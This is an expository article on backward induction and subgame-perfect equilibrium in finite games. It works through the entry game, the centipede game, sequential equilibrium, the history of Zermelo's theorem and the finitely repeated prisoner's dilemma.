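# Backward induction and subgame perfection in finite games with several rounds, sequential moves and reporting stages

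## Game trees, strategies and subgames

Backward induction is a method for predicting how people will play a game that has several moves. The analyst starts at the last decision, works out what the player there would choose, and works back to the opening move. Subgame perfection is a test for such predictions. A prediction passes if no player would gain by departing from it alone, either in the whole game or in any part that could be a game of its own, including parts that play would never reach. Both ideas belong to non-cooperative game theory, the study of people, firms or states whose choices affect one another and who cannot sign binding contracts. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, applies them to situations including interest groups bidding for legislators' votes, firms racing to develop a technology, and chess.

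### Payoffs, dominance and Nash equilibrium

A game has players, actions and payoffs. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. It need not be money. Bonanno (2015) gives the case of a senior partner who offers a junior partner either half of $100,000 or only $30,000 of it. If the junior partner refuses, a court settles the matter and she gets $20,000. She should take the $30,000 if she cares only about her own money. But if she would give up $10,000 to punish an unfair offer, refusing has the higher payoff for her. The payoffs must include everything a player cares about before anyone solves the game.

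The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Its name comes from a story about two suspects, questioned in separate rooms, who can each gain by betraying the other. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. In the table, Player 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

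If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for Player 1 whatever Player 2 does, which means it strictly dominates cooperating. One choice weakly dominates another if it is never worse and is better in at least one case. If a lone cooperator got 1 instead of 0, defecting would only weakly dominate cooperating, because Player 1 would get 1 from either choice when Player 2 defects.

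A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. In symbols, let s stand for all the players' strategies together, s₋ᵢ for everyone's except player i's, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(r, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every other strategy r that i could use. In the prisoner's dilemma the only one is for both to defect. Both players would rather have 3 each than 1 each, but from mutual cooperation either of them can move alone from 3 to 5. Note the sign "≥" in the condition. A player who is merely indifferent between two strategies has no reason to switch, and the weak threat in the entry game below survives on exactly that.

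Some games have no Nash equilibrium if each player must pick one strategy with certainty. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so one of them always wants to switch. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium when players may randomise.

### Trees, histories and information sets

A table of this kind leaves out the order of moves. Osborne describes each player in it as choosing a plan once and for all, unable to reconsider as events unfold. A game tree shows the order, starting from a single position where one player moves. Each available action is a branch leading to a new position, where another player (or the same one) moves, and so on until a branch ends in a list of payoffs.

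Suppose Player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma moves first and Player 2 sees this move before choosing. The tree starts with two branches for Player 1, cooperate and defect. Each leads to a position where Player 2 has the same two branches, so the tree has four ends, with the payoffs from the four cells of the table. A history is the record of everything done up to a given point. "Player 1 cooperated" is a history after which Player 2 still has to move, and "Player 1 cooperated, Player 2 defected" is a history that ends the game, with payoffs 0 and 5. This version has perfect information, which means that every player moves alone and knows everything that has happened so far.

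If Player 1's move is hidden, the tree keeps the same branches and payoffs, but Player 2 can no longer tell the two positions apart. Together they form one information set, which consists of all the positions that the player who moves cannot tell apart at that point. This game is the original prisoner's dilemma again, because it makes no difference who chooses first if nobody can see the choice. Every position in an information set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to tell the positions apart. The usual theory also assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did earlier.

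A player's strategy names an action at each of that player's information sets. Suppose Player 1 and then Player 2 choose whether to cooperate or defect. If Player 2 cannot see Player 1's move, Player 2 has one information set and therefore two strategies. If Player 2 can see it, there are two information sets and four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy Player 1, or do the opposite. A strategy cannot depend on something the player does not know. In Bonanno's example, an employer telephones two job candidates in an order he keeps secret, calling the second if the first declines. A candidate might like to accept a first offer but reject one that the other candidate has already declined. She cannot tell which offer she is getting, so her only strategies are to say yes or to say no.

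Letting Player 2 see Player 1's move does not help the players to cooperate. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, note that the sequential prisoner's dilemma still has a single Nash equilibrium, in which Player 1 defects and Player 2 defects after either move. If Player 2 plans to copy Player 1's move, Player 1 does best to cooperate and get 3 instead of 1. But this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, because once Player 1 has cooperated, Player 2 gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by copying.

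Defecting is a dominant action at each of Player 2's information sets, meaning that it is better for Player 2 than any other action, whatever the other players do and whichever position in the set is the true one. But as a whole strategy, "always defect" only weakly dominates "copy". The two strategies differ only in what Player 2 does after Player 1 cooperates, so if Player 1 defects, that position is never reached and both give the same payoff.

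### The entry game

That gap matters more in a game about a market. One firm, the incumbent, has the market to itself, and another firm, the entrant, is thinking of coming in. The tree is short:

- The entrant stays out. The entrant gets 0 and the incumbent 2.
- The entrant enters, and the incumbent then chooses:
  - to accommodate, which gives each firm 1;
  - to fight, say with a price war, which gives each firm −1.

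The incumbent has one information set, so its strategies are "accommodate if entered" and "fight if entered". The table lists the entrant's payoff first.

| | Accommodate if entered | Fight if entered |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. The entrant's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if it stayed out, and the incumbent's would drop from 1 to −1 if it fought.

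The other equilibrium is "stay out" together with "fight if entered". If the incumbent plans to fight, the entrant gets −1 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it stays out. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever it has planned, so it cannot gain by changing its plan. But this equilibrium depends on a threat that the incumbent would not carry out. After entry, the incumbent would get 1 from accommodating and −1 from fighting, so it would accommodate. An entrant who anticipates this will ignore the threat. The threat can deter entry even if it is not certain. If the incumbent planned to fight with probability p, entering would give the entrant 1 − 2p on average, so staying out is optimal whenever p is at least one half.

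Osborne adds an objection that does not depend on clever entrants. The usual reason for believing in a Nash equilibrium is that people who play often enough learn what the others do. An entrant who always stays out never sees how the incumbent responds to entry, so the belief that it will fight is never tested. If entrants sometimes come in, by mistake or as an experiment, the incumbent has to respond, and fighting is then the worse choice for it.

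This analysis assumes that the incumbent cannot commit in advance to fighting. If it could do so before the entrant moves, the entrant would stay out and the incumbent would get 2 instead of 1, so it would benefit from having fewer options. Announcing that it will fight is not enough, because the incumbent can change its mind after entry. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, the German economist Reinhard Selten repeated the entry game against a series of entrants, raising the question of whether a reputation for fighting could replace a binding commitment.

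### Subgames and subgame-perfect equilibrium

Selten had in effect already dealt with the single entry game in 1965, when he proposed a stricter kind of equilibrium based on subgames. A subgame is a part of a game that begins at a position known to the mover, contains everything that can follow, and does not cut through any information set. The whole game counts as a subgame of itself. In a game with perfect information, a subgame starts at every position where someone has to move, so the entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the part after entry, in which only the incumbent moves.

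Games with hidden moves are less simple. In an example from Bonanno, Ann picks a red or a black card, shows it to Bob and lays it face down. Carla comes into the room, and Bob tells her a colour, which may be false. Carla then guesses the card's colour. If she is right, Ann and Bob each pay her a dollar, and if she is wrong, she pays each of them a dollar.

When Bob is about to speak after Ann has picked red, he knows exactly where he is in the tree, but the part of the tree that starts there is not a subgame. One of its branches leads to Carla hearing "red" when the card is red. Carla cannot tell this position from the one where she hears "red" and the card is black, which comes after Ann picks black. Treating the part after a red card as a separate game would split Carla's information set, and in that game she would know the colour of the card. The same argument applies to the part after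 a black card, so the only subgame is the whole game.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, that form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. With perfect information the condition looks almost like the one for a Nash equilibrium, except that it has to hold from every history h after which some player i moves:

uᵢ(s from h) ≥ uᵢ(r, s₋ᵢ from h)

Here "from h" means that play starts at h, however it got there, and then follows the strategies. The strategies "stay out" and "fight if entered" violate the inequality when h is the history in which the entrant has entered, because fighting gives the incumbent −1 and accommodating gives it 1. This equilibrium is therefore not subgame perfect. "Enter" and "accommodate if entered" satisfy the inequality both from the start and after entry, and are the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

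Subgame perfection adds to the requirements of Nash equilibrium only at positions that play does not reach. Osborne shows that if your plan is the best one at the start, given what the others will do, it is still the best one at every later point it leads to, because you could have included any later improvement in the original plan. Nash equilibrium does not require players' choices to be optimal at positions off that path, so it can include empty threats.

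The table alone therefore does not determine which equilibria are subgame perfect. If the incumbent in the entry game must decide whether to commit to a price war before it learns whether the entrant has come in, the table stays the same, but the incumbent's two positions now form one information set. The only subgame is then the whole game, so "stay out" with "fight if entered" is subgame perfect. Selten made the general point in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), where he also renamed his 1965 concept from "perfect" to "subgame perfect". He thought the earlier name had been premature because the 1965 definition did not remove every difficulty about unreached parts of a game. He kept "perfect" for a narrower concept. Every equilibrium that is perfect in this newer sense is also subgame perfect, but the reverse does not hold.

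### Why a strategy covers positions it never reaches

A player's strategy must specify an action even at positions that the player's own earlier choices rule out. Osborne concedes that this is not what people ordinarily mean by a plan, and Apt and Simon call the notion "overdefined". They describe reduced strategies, which omit such positions but still determine how the game goes. Reduced strategies are enough for finding Nash equilibria.

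For subgame perfection it is not, as a small game from Osborne's chapter shows. Player 1 can stop at once, for payoffs of 2 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2, or go on. If Player 1 goes on, Player 2 can stop, for payoffs of 3 and 1, or pass the move back. Player 1 then ends the game by choosing G, for payoffs of 1 and 2, or H, for payoffs of 0 and 0.

Whether Player 1 should stop at once depends on what Player 2 would do, and that depends on what Player 1 would do at the end. If Player 1 would choose G, Player 2 passes the move back and gets 2 instead of 1. Player 1 then gets 1, so stopping at once and getting 2 is better. If Player 1 would choose H, Player 2 stops, so Player 1 should continue and get 3. If Player 1's strategy were only "stop", we could not check whether stopping is sensible. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, Player 1's full strategy is "stop at once, and choose G at the end",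 although a player who stops at once never reaches the end.

The unused half of such a plan can be read as covering mistakes: it specifies what Player 1 will do after meaning to stop but continuing by accident. Bonanno compares it to instructions for an agent who might blunder. It can also be read as Player 2's belief about what Player 1 would do, rather than as a plan. The two readings differ over what Player 2 should conclude when asked to move. On the first, Player 1 has slipped, and Player 2 learns nothing from this about what Player 1 will do at the end. On the second, Player 1 has just made a move that, by Player 2's own belief, a sensible Player 1 would never make.

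## Solving a game from its last decision

In Osborne's small game, we had to know what Player 1 would do at the end before we could tell whether Player 1 should stop at once. Backward induction solves any finite game with perfect information by working in this order, from the last decision back to the first.

### The procedure

The analyst starts with the whole game tree and repeats three steps:

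1. Find a position from which every action ends the game. A finite tree always has one, because the last decision on the longest path through the tree qualifies.
2. Pick the action there with the highest payoff for the player who moves, and note it down.
3. Remove the branches after this position and write in their place the payoffs that the chosen action leads to.

Each step makes the tree smaller, until only the starting position remains, with one payoff for each player. The noted actions give every player a complete strategy, including what to do at positions that play will not reach. The payoffs written in at a position are its continuation payoffs, meaning what each player will get from the rest of the game if everyone takes the noted actions.

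In the entry game, the analyst starts with the incumbent's response to entry, notes "accommodate" and writes 1, 1 at the end of the branch "enter". The entrant then compares 1 from entering with 0 from staying out, and enters. If two actions had tied for the highest payoff, the analyst could have picked either, and different picks can lead to different solutions. The order in which the analyst solves separate branches matters less. Apt and Simon point out that the parts of the tree that follow different actions are independent, so several processors could solve them at the same time.

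Some games include chance moves, such as a roll of dice. No player chooses at such a position, so the analyst assigns it the average of the payoffs that can follow, weighted by their probabilities. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, describes the procedure this way, using best choices at players' positions and expected payoffs at chance positions.

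Suppose that after entry there is a one in four chance that the market shrinks, and that the incumbent sees whether this has happened before it responds. If the market shrinks, accommodating gives the entrant −2 and the incumbent 0, and fighting gives each firm −3. Otherwise the payoffs are the same as before. The incumbent accommodates in both cases, so the entrant's expected payoff from entering is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−2) = 0.25, and it enters. If the chance of the market shrinking were more than one in three, the entrant would stay out.

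Averages of this kind make sense only if the sizes of the payoffs matter, not just their order. If the entrant got 10 instead of 1 in a healthy market, it would rank the outcomes the same way, but it would now enter even if the market had a 50% chance of shrinking.

The analyst visits each position once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the tree. If players have b actions at every turn and the game lasts m moves, the tree has bᵐ ends, a number that rises quickly as the game gets longer. With ten actions and six moves, there are a million ends and 111,111 decisions, which a computer can handle easily. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in their lecture slides *Backward Induction*, put the tree for chess at around 10¹⁵⁰ positions, far too many to write down.

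In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, computer scientists call backward induction minimax. One number per position is then enough to represent both players' payoffs, and a program can skip parts of the tree using alpha-beta pruning. For example, if White has already found a move that secures a draw, and Black has a winning reply to the next move White considers, White can discard that move without looking at Black's other replies.

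### The centipede game

Rosenthal's paper also contains an early example of what economists now call the centipede game. Two players take turns, and at each turn the mover can end the game or let it go on. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran an experiment with a four-move version in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). The game starts with two piles of money, one of 40 cents and one of 10 cents. Player 1 can pass or take the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves the smaller pile to Player 2. Each pass doubles both piles and gives the other player the same choice. If both players pass every time, the game ends after the fourth pass and Player 1 gets the larger pile.

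The table works through the game from its last move to its first. Player 1's payoff, in dollars, comes first in each pair, and the two numbers the mover compares are in bold.

| Move | Who moves | If the mover takes | If the mover passes and the rest goes as solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Player 2 | 0.80, **3.20** | 6.40, **1.60** |
| 3 | Player 1 | **1.60**, 0.40 | **0.80**, 3.20 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 0.20, **0.80** | 1.60, **0.40** |
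| 1 | Player 1 | **0.40**, 0.10 | **0.20**, 0.80 |

At move 4, Player 2 gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, and therefore takes. Player 1 would then get only $0.80 by passing at move 3, so Player 1 takes $1.60 instead. That would leave Player 2 with $0.40 after passing at move 2, so Player 2 takes $0.80 there. At move 1, Player 1 therefore gets $0.40 by taking and $0.20 by passing, and takes. The solution is for each player to take at every turn, so the game ends at move 1 with $0.40 for Player 1 and $0.10 for Player 2. If both had passed throughout, each would have received sixteen times as much.

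At each decision, the mover compares the larger pile now with the smaller pile after it has doubled. The larger pile is four times the smaller one, so passing always halves the mover's payoff. A longer game would therefore have the same solution. The players would pass only if the piles grew more than fourfold with each pass.

In every Nash equilibrium Player 1 takes at the first move, so the solution, unlike that of the entry game, does not depend on ruling out an empty threat. If Player 2 planned to pass at move 2, Player 1 would do better to pass and then take at move 3, but Player 2 would then want to take at move 2. There are four Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises, and they differ only in what the players plan to do at moves 3 and 4. Only the one in which both players take at every turn is subgame perfect.

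The players have no way to commit themselves, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Backward Induction* explain for a similar game with three moves. Suppose Player 2 could sign a binding promise to pass at move 4. Player 1 would then pass at move 3, to get $6.40 instead of $1.60. Player 2 would pass at move 2, to get $1.60 instead of 80 cents, and Player 1 would pass at move 1. By giving up the chance to take $3.20, Player 2 would raise their own payoff from 10 cents to $1.60. Without such a promise, the solution is the one in the table. However, most people in the experiment passed on their first move, and theorists disagree about whether rational players must take at once.

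### Checking one action at a time

At each move of the centipede game, we compared taking with passing once and then returning to the plan. A player could also depart from the plan in several places, for instance by passing at both turns. The one-shot deviation principle makes it unnecessary to check such combinations. It says that in a finite game with perfect information, a set of strategies s is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player can gain, at any position, by changing only the action there and then going back to the original strategy. In symbols, for every history h after which some player i moves, and every action a available to i at that point,

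uᵢ(s from h) ≥ uᵢ(s from h followed by a).

One half of the proof is short. If a player could gain by changing a single action at some decision, the strategies would not form a Nash equilibrium in the subgame that starts at that decision, because changing one action is a way of changing a strategy.

For the other half, suppose that no single change raises a player's payoff, but that from some position onwards player i has a strategy r that does better than i's original strategy in s. Because the game is finite, at least one of the positions in this part of the game where the two strategies choose different actions has no further differences after it. From that position on, r is the original strategy with a single change, so we can put the original action back without lowering i's payoff. This gives a strategy that is at least as good as r and has one difference fewer. Repeating the step until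 no differences are left gives the original strategy, which is therefore at least as good as r. This contradicts the assumption that r does better.

In the equilibrium of Osborne's small game, for example, Player 1 stops at once and would choose G at the end, and Player 2 would pass the move back. Going on and then choosing H would give Player 1 a payoff of 0. Switching from H to G would raise it to 1, and stopping at once would raise it to 2.

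The proof also works with chance moves. If play reaches the changed position only with some probability, restoring the original action changes the expected payoff by that probability times a nonnegative amount.

The principle saves a lot of work. According to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, the centipede game is named for a version with 100 moves. Each player in that version has 50 turns and therefore 2⁵⁰ strategies (more than 10¹⁵), but only 50 single actions to check.

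The proof works only if the game ends. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes give the example of a single player who chooses between "good" and "bad" every day, forever. The player gets 1 for choosing "good" every day and 0 otherwise. Someone who plans to choose "bad" every day cannot gain by switching to "good" on one day, since the payoff is still 0, but switching on all days would give 1. The proof fails here because there is no last day on which the two plans differ. According to the textbook chapters in Bocconi University's *Sequential Games*, the principle still holds in a very large class of infinite games, as long as they are sufficiently regular.

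### Why the procedure finds every subgame-perfect equilibrium

Apt and Simon prove that in finite games with perfect information, the possible results of backward induction are exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria in which no player randomises.

No matter how the analyst breaks ties, the payoffs written at each position are those that result from following the noted actions from there. The action noted at a position therefore gives the mover at least as much as any other action would if the noted actions were followed afterwards. No player can gain by changing the action at a single position, so by the one-shot deviation principle the strategies are a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

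Backward induction can also produce any subgame-perfect equilibrium. At a position where every action ends the game, the equilibrium action must give the mover the highest available payoff, since otherwise the mover would gain by switching in that subgame. The analyst can therefore pick the same action. Now take an earlier position, and suppose the analyst has already matched the equilibrium everywhere after it. The payoffs written in after each action are then the ones the equilibrium leads to, so the equilibrium action must again give the mover the highest available payoff, and the analyst can pick it. Repeating this step back to the start of the game reproduces the whole equilibrium.

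Each step can always be completed, because a finite set of actions always contains a best one. Every finite game with perfect information therefore has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In *Games of Perfect Information*, Etessami credits this theorem to Harold Kuhn, who published it in 1953.

Matching pennies gains an equilibrium without randomising under perfect information, when the second player can see the first coin. The second player then always picks the winning face, and the first player loses whatever they choose. Rosenthal remarks that players with perfect information have little reason to randomise, because everyone who moves later will see the result.

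### When the mover does not know the position

At an information set with a single position, the mover takes the action with the highest payoff. If some moves are hidden, an information set may contain several positions, and the payoffs depend on which position the mover is actually in. If the same action is best in all of them, the mover takes it. Otherwise, the best action depends on the true position.

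Suppose the entrant can enter on a small or large scale, and the incumbent sees the entry but not its scale. Staying out gives the entrant 0 and the incumbent 2, as before. The table shows the payoffs after entry, with the entrant's first.

| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter on a small scale** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Enter on a large scale** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Against a small entrant, the incumbent gets 1 from accommodating and −1 from fighting. Against a large one, it gets 0 from accommodating and −2 from fighting. Accommodating is therefore dominant at this information set, and the incumbent doesn't need a belief about the scale of entry. The analyst replaces the incumbent's move with the payoffs from accommodating, which are (1, 1) after small entry and (2, 0) after large entry, with the entrant's payoff first. The entrant gets 0 from staying out, 1 from small entry and 2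 from large entry, so it enters on a large scale.

Subgame perfection alone does not give this result. The only subgame is the whole game, so the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight any entry is subgame perfect, even though fighting is the worse action at both of the incumbent's positions. Selten's narrower concept of perfect equilibrium rules it out because players must allow for a small chance of mistakes. If there is any chance that the entrant comes in by accident, the incumbent does worse by planning to fight.

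Suppose the incumbent can quickly drive out a small entrant and become a monopolist again, so that fighting small entry gives it 2 instead of −1, while the other payoffs stay the same.

| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter on a small scale** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Enter on a large scale** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

The incumbent now wants to fight a small entrant and accommodate a large one, but it cannot see which it is facing. Backward induction stops here because the incumbent's best action depends on its belief about the entrant's size. If it thinks the entrant is small with probability p, its expected payoff is p from accommodating and 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 from fighting. It should fight if p is greater than two thirds and accommodate if p is less.

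If the players' strategies lead to an information set, the belief there follows from those strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If the entrant's strategy is to enter on a large scale, p is 0 and the incumbent accommodates. The entrant gets 2 and has no reason to change. But if the entrant's strategy is to stay out, entry has probability zero, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the incumbent should believe if it happens anyway. Milchtaich, an economist at Bar-Ilan University, describes the standard remedy, which is to make the beliefs part of the solution.

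Kreps and Wilson (1982) developed this idea in *Sequential Equilibria*. Their solution consists of a strategy for each player and a belief at every information set, including those that play does not reach. The strategies must be sequentially rational, meaning that at every information set, the mover's plan from there on is the best available, given the mover's belief and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must, roughly, be ones that players could reach by Bayes' rule if everyone made mistakes with very small probabilities, so that every position was possible. Strategies and beliefs that meet both requirements form a sequential equilibrium.

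If the entrant means to stay out but enters by mistake on a small scale 3 times in 1,000 and on a large scale once in 1,000, an incumbent that sees entry will put the probability of small entry at three quarters and fight, so the entrant is right to stay out. Making both mistakes rarer in the same proportion does not change the belief, so "stay out" with "fight if entered" is a sequential equilibrium. If the two mistakes were equally likely, the belief would be one half, the incumbent would accommodate, and the entrant would do better to enter. Kreps and Wilson's conditions do not restrict which mistake is more likely, so they allow both the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out and the one with large entry.

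In some games, the analyst can use a subgame instead of assumptions about mistakes. Suppose the entrant first publicly decides whether to enter, then secretly chooses its scale. A subgame now starts after entry, and in it neither firm sees the other's choice. The analyst can find a Nash equilibrium of the whole subgame and replace the subgame with the equilibrium payoffs.

With the payoffs of the first table, splitting the entrant's decision in two removes the empty threat to fight, because the only equilibrium of this subgame is large entry with accommodation. With those of the second table, the subgame has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, so the split does not settle whether the entrant enters. The entrant enters if the equilibrium is large entry with accommodation, which gives it 2, and stays out if the equilibrium is small entry with fighting, which gives it −1.

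### Origins of the method

Many textbooks credit backward induction to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper into English and found that he did not use the method. They suggest the language barrier may partly explain the confusion.

Zermelo asked what it means for a chess player to be in a winning position, and whether mathematics could define this without talking about perfect players. He considered the set of all possible continuations from a position and worked out what that set must contain for White to be able to force a win. If White cannot force a win, it may still be able to hold out forever, which Zermelo counted as a draw. Otherwise Black can force a win. Modern statements of "Zermelo's theorem" come from this division: either White can force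 a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. He did not find out which holds for the opening position, and remarked that chess would no longer be a game if someone did. He also did not show that the first player cannot lose, though some later authors credit him with this.

Zermelo's argument could not have started from the last decision, because he assumed no rule that ends a drawn game, so play could go on for ever. He was mainly interested in how long it takes to force a win. He claimed that a player who can force a win can do so in no more moves than there are positions in the game, because in a longer win some position would occur twice, and the player could win sooner by making the later move the first time. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes König pointed out a gap in this proof, which assumed that the opponent would also respond the same way both times. Zermelo supplied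 a new proof in an appendix to König's paper. László Kalmár, another Hungarian, then showed that the original idea of avoiding repetition could work, even in games with infinitely many positions.

Working backwards was applied to problems with a single decision-maker before it was applied to games. The English mathematician Arthur Cayley used it in 1875 on a problem about when to stop drawing lottery tickets. According to Schwalbe and Walker, the first proof by backward induction in game theory seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They add that Kuhn's 1953 paper was the first to mention Zermelo in connection with induction.

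In 1965, Selten turned the procedure into a condition on equilibria, which also applies to games where players move at the same time. He introduced this condition in a German article on "an oligopoly model with demand inertia" (Henderson's translation of the title in the *Concise Encyclopedia of Economics*). In his 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he proved that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one perfect equilibrium. Since every perfect equilibrium is also subgame perfect, this extended Kuhn's result to games with hidden moves, although players may have to randomise in those games.

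## Finitely repeated games and the prisoner's dilemma

In a finitely repeated game, the same players play the same game, called the stage game, several times and know from the start how many rounds there will be. Everyone sees what the others did in earlier rounds, and each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from all rounds.

If the players move simultaneously within a round, the analyst replaces the round with the payoffs of its Nash equilibrium, as in the entry game where the entrant chooses its scale in secret. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (Hedges, 2018) describes this as the one step that simultaneous moves add to backward induction.

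### The prisoner's dilemma played twice

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma, see the result, and play it once more. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Each player has five information sets, one in the first round and one after each of the four possible first-round outcomes. That makes 2⁵ = 32 strategies each, so a table of the whole game would have 1,024 cells. Backward induction needs only five tables with four cells each.

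We start with the last round. If both players cooperated in the first round, each already has 3, and adding 3 to every cell gives the following totals.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Player 1 cooperated and Player 2 defected, we add 0 and 5 instead.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
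|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |

Player 2's large lead in this table does not change what either player should do now. In both tables, a player who defects instead of cooperating gains 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, just as in a single game. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* gives the general reason: adding a constant to a player's payoffs does not change that player's preferences. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the second round after each of the four histories.

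Each player therefore gets 1 from the second round no matter what happens in the first. We add this continuation payoff to both players' payoffs in every cell of the first-round matrix.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual defection is again the only Nash equilibrium. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both players defect in the first round and defect in the second after every history. Each gets 2 in total, but would get 6 if both cooperated in both rounds.

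Player 2 might try to do better by promising to cooperate in the second round if Player 1 cooperates in the first. This promise is empty, like the incumbent's threat in the entry game. By the second round, Player 2 has already benefited from Player 1's cooperation and gains by breaking the promise, so Player 1 has no reason to rely on it.

### Any number of rounds

The same thing happens with any stage game that has exactly one Nash equilibrium e, counting equilibria in which players randomise. If the players play the stage game T times, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game is for them to play e in every round after every history.

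The proof works back from round T. Take any history h that leads to the last round, and let Wᵢ(h) be what player i has earned so far. If the players now choose the actions a, player i ends up with

Wᵢ(h) + uᵢ(a).

The first term is the same in every cell of the last round's table, so it cannot affect any comparison. The last round therefore has the same Nash equilibria as the stage game, and the players must play e.

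Now take an earlier round t, and suppose we have already shown that the players will play e in all later rounds after every history. Choosing the actions a in round t then gives player i a total of

Wᵢ(h) + uᵢ(a) + (T − t)uᵢ(e).

The last term, the continuation payoff, is also the same in every cell. If the actions in round t were not a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, some player could gain by changing their action in that round and then returning to their original strategy. The players must therefore play e in round t as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to round 1, so there is no other subgame-perfect equilibrium.

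It remains to check that playing the stage-game equilibrium e in every round, whatever happened earlier, is a subgame perfect equilibrium. If the others do this, a player's current action does not affect the others' later play. The player therefore does best by choosing a best response in each round separately, and the player's action in e is a best response.

The theorem also covers games whose only equilibrium involves randomising. In matching pennies, each player's only equilibrium strategy is to show heads with probability one half. If the players meet ten times, both should do so in every round, even if one has lost the first nine.

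The number of rounds does not matter either, as long as it is finite and the players know it. In a prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 rounds, each player gets 1,000 in the subgame-perfect equilibrium, but would get 3,000 if both always cooperated. If the stage game has several equilibria with different payoffs, the players may be able to reward or punish each other by choosing among them, and the proof fails. Osborne (2018), in *Microeconomic Theory II*, notes that the proof only requires each player to get the same payoff in every equilibrium of the stage game, because the continuation payoffs are then still constant.

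MIT OpenCourseWare attributes the result to the players' inability to commit to a plan for the last round. One remedy is to let them stake money. If a player lost a deposit of more than 2 by defecting, defecting would leave that player worse off even in the last round, where it gains at most 2. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) shows that a finitely repeated game with a suitable deposit scheme can have a subgame-perfect equilibrium with any feasible payoffs that give each player more than that player's worst equilibrium payoff in the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma, these payoffs include 3 each per round.

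The proof also assumes that a player can change their action in one round without changing the rest of their plan. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) uses a different solution concept, in which a player picks a single probability of following a rule and applies it at every history. The rule in the paper's example is the grim strategy, which is to cooperate until someone defects and to defect from then on. A player who departs from it with a small probability is about equally likely to do so in any round, so they cannot reserve the departure for the last round. With our payoffs, defecting on a cooperator gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every remaining round. In a three-round game, an average of one round remains after the departure, so the expected gain and loss are equal. With three or more rounds, full cooperation is an equilibrium in this sense. It isn't subgame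 perfect, since a player who could change only their action in the last round would defect there.

### Dominance in one round and in the whole game

People sometimes explain the result by saying that defecting is dominant, which is true of the last round. At each information set there, defecting is better whatever the other player does, and nobody can respond afterwards.

In the first of two rounds, defecting is dominant only if we hold later play fixed. It is dominant in the table with the continuation payoffs, where Player 1 gets 6 instead of 4 by defecting if Player 2 cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if Player 2 defects. But we could write that table only because we had already shown that both players would defect in the second round whatever happened in the first. If Player 2's second-round move could depend on the first round, Player 2 might respond to a defection in a way that lowers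 Player 1's payoff by more than defecting gains.

"Always defect" is not a dominant strategy of the whole game. The table compares Player 1's options when Player 2 plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Player 1's previous move, and when Player 2 always defects.

| Player 1's actions in the two rounds | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
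| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 3 + 5 = **8** | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Defect, defect | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = **2** |

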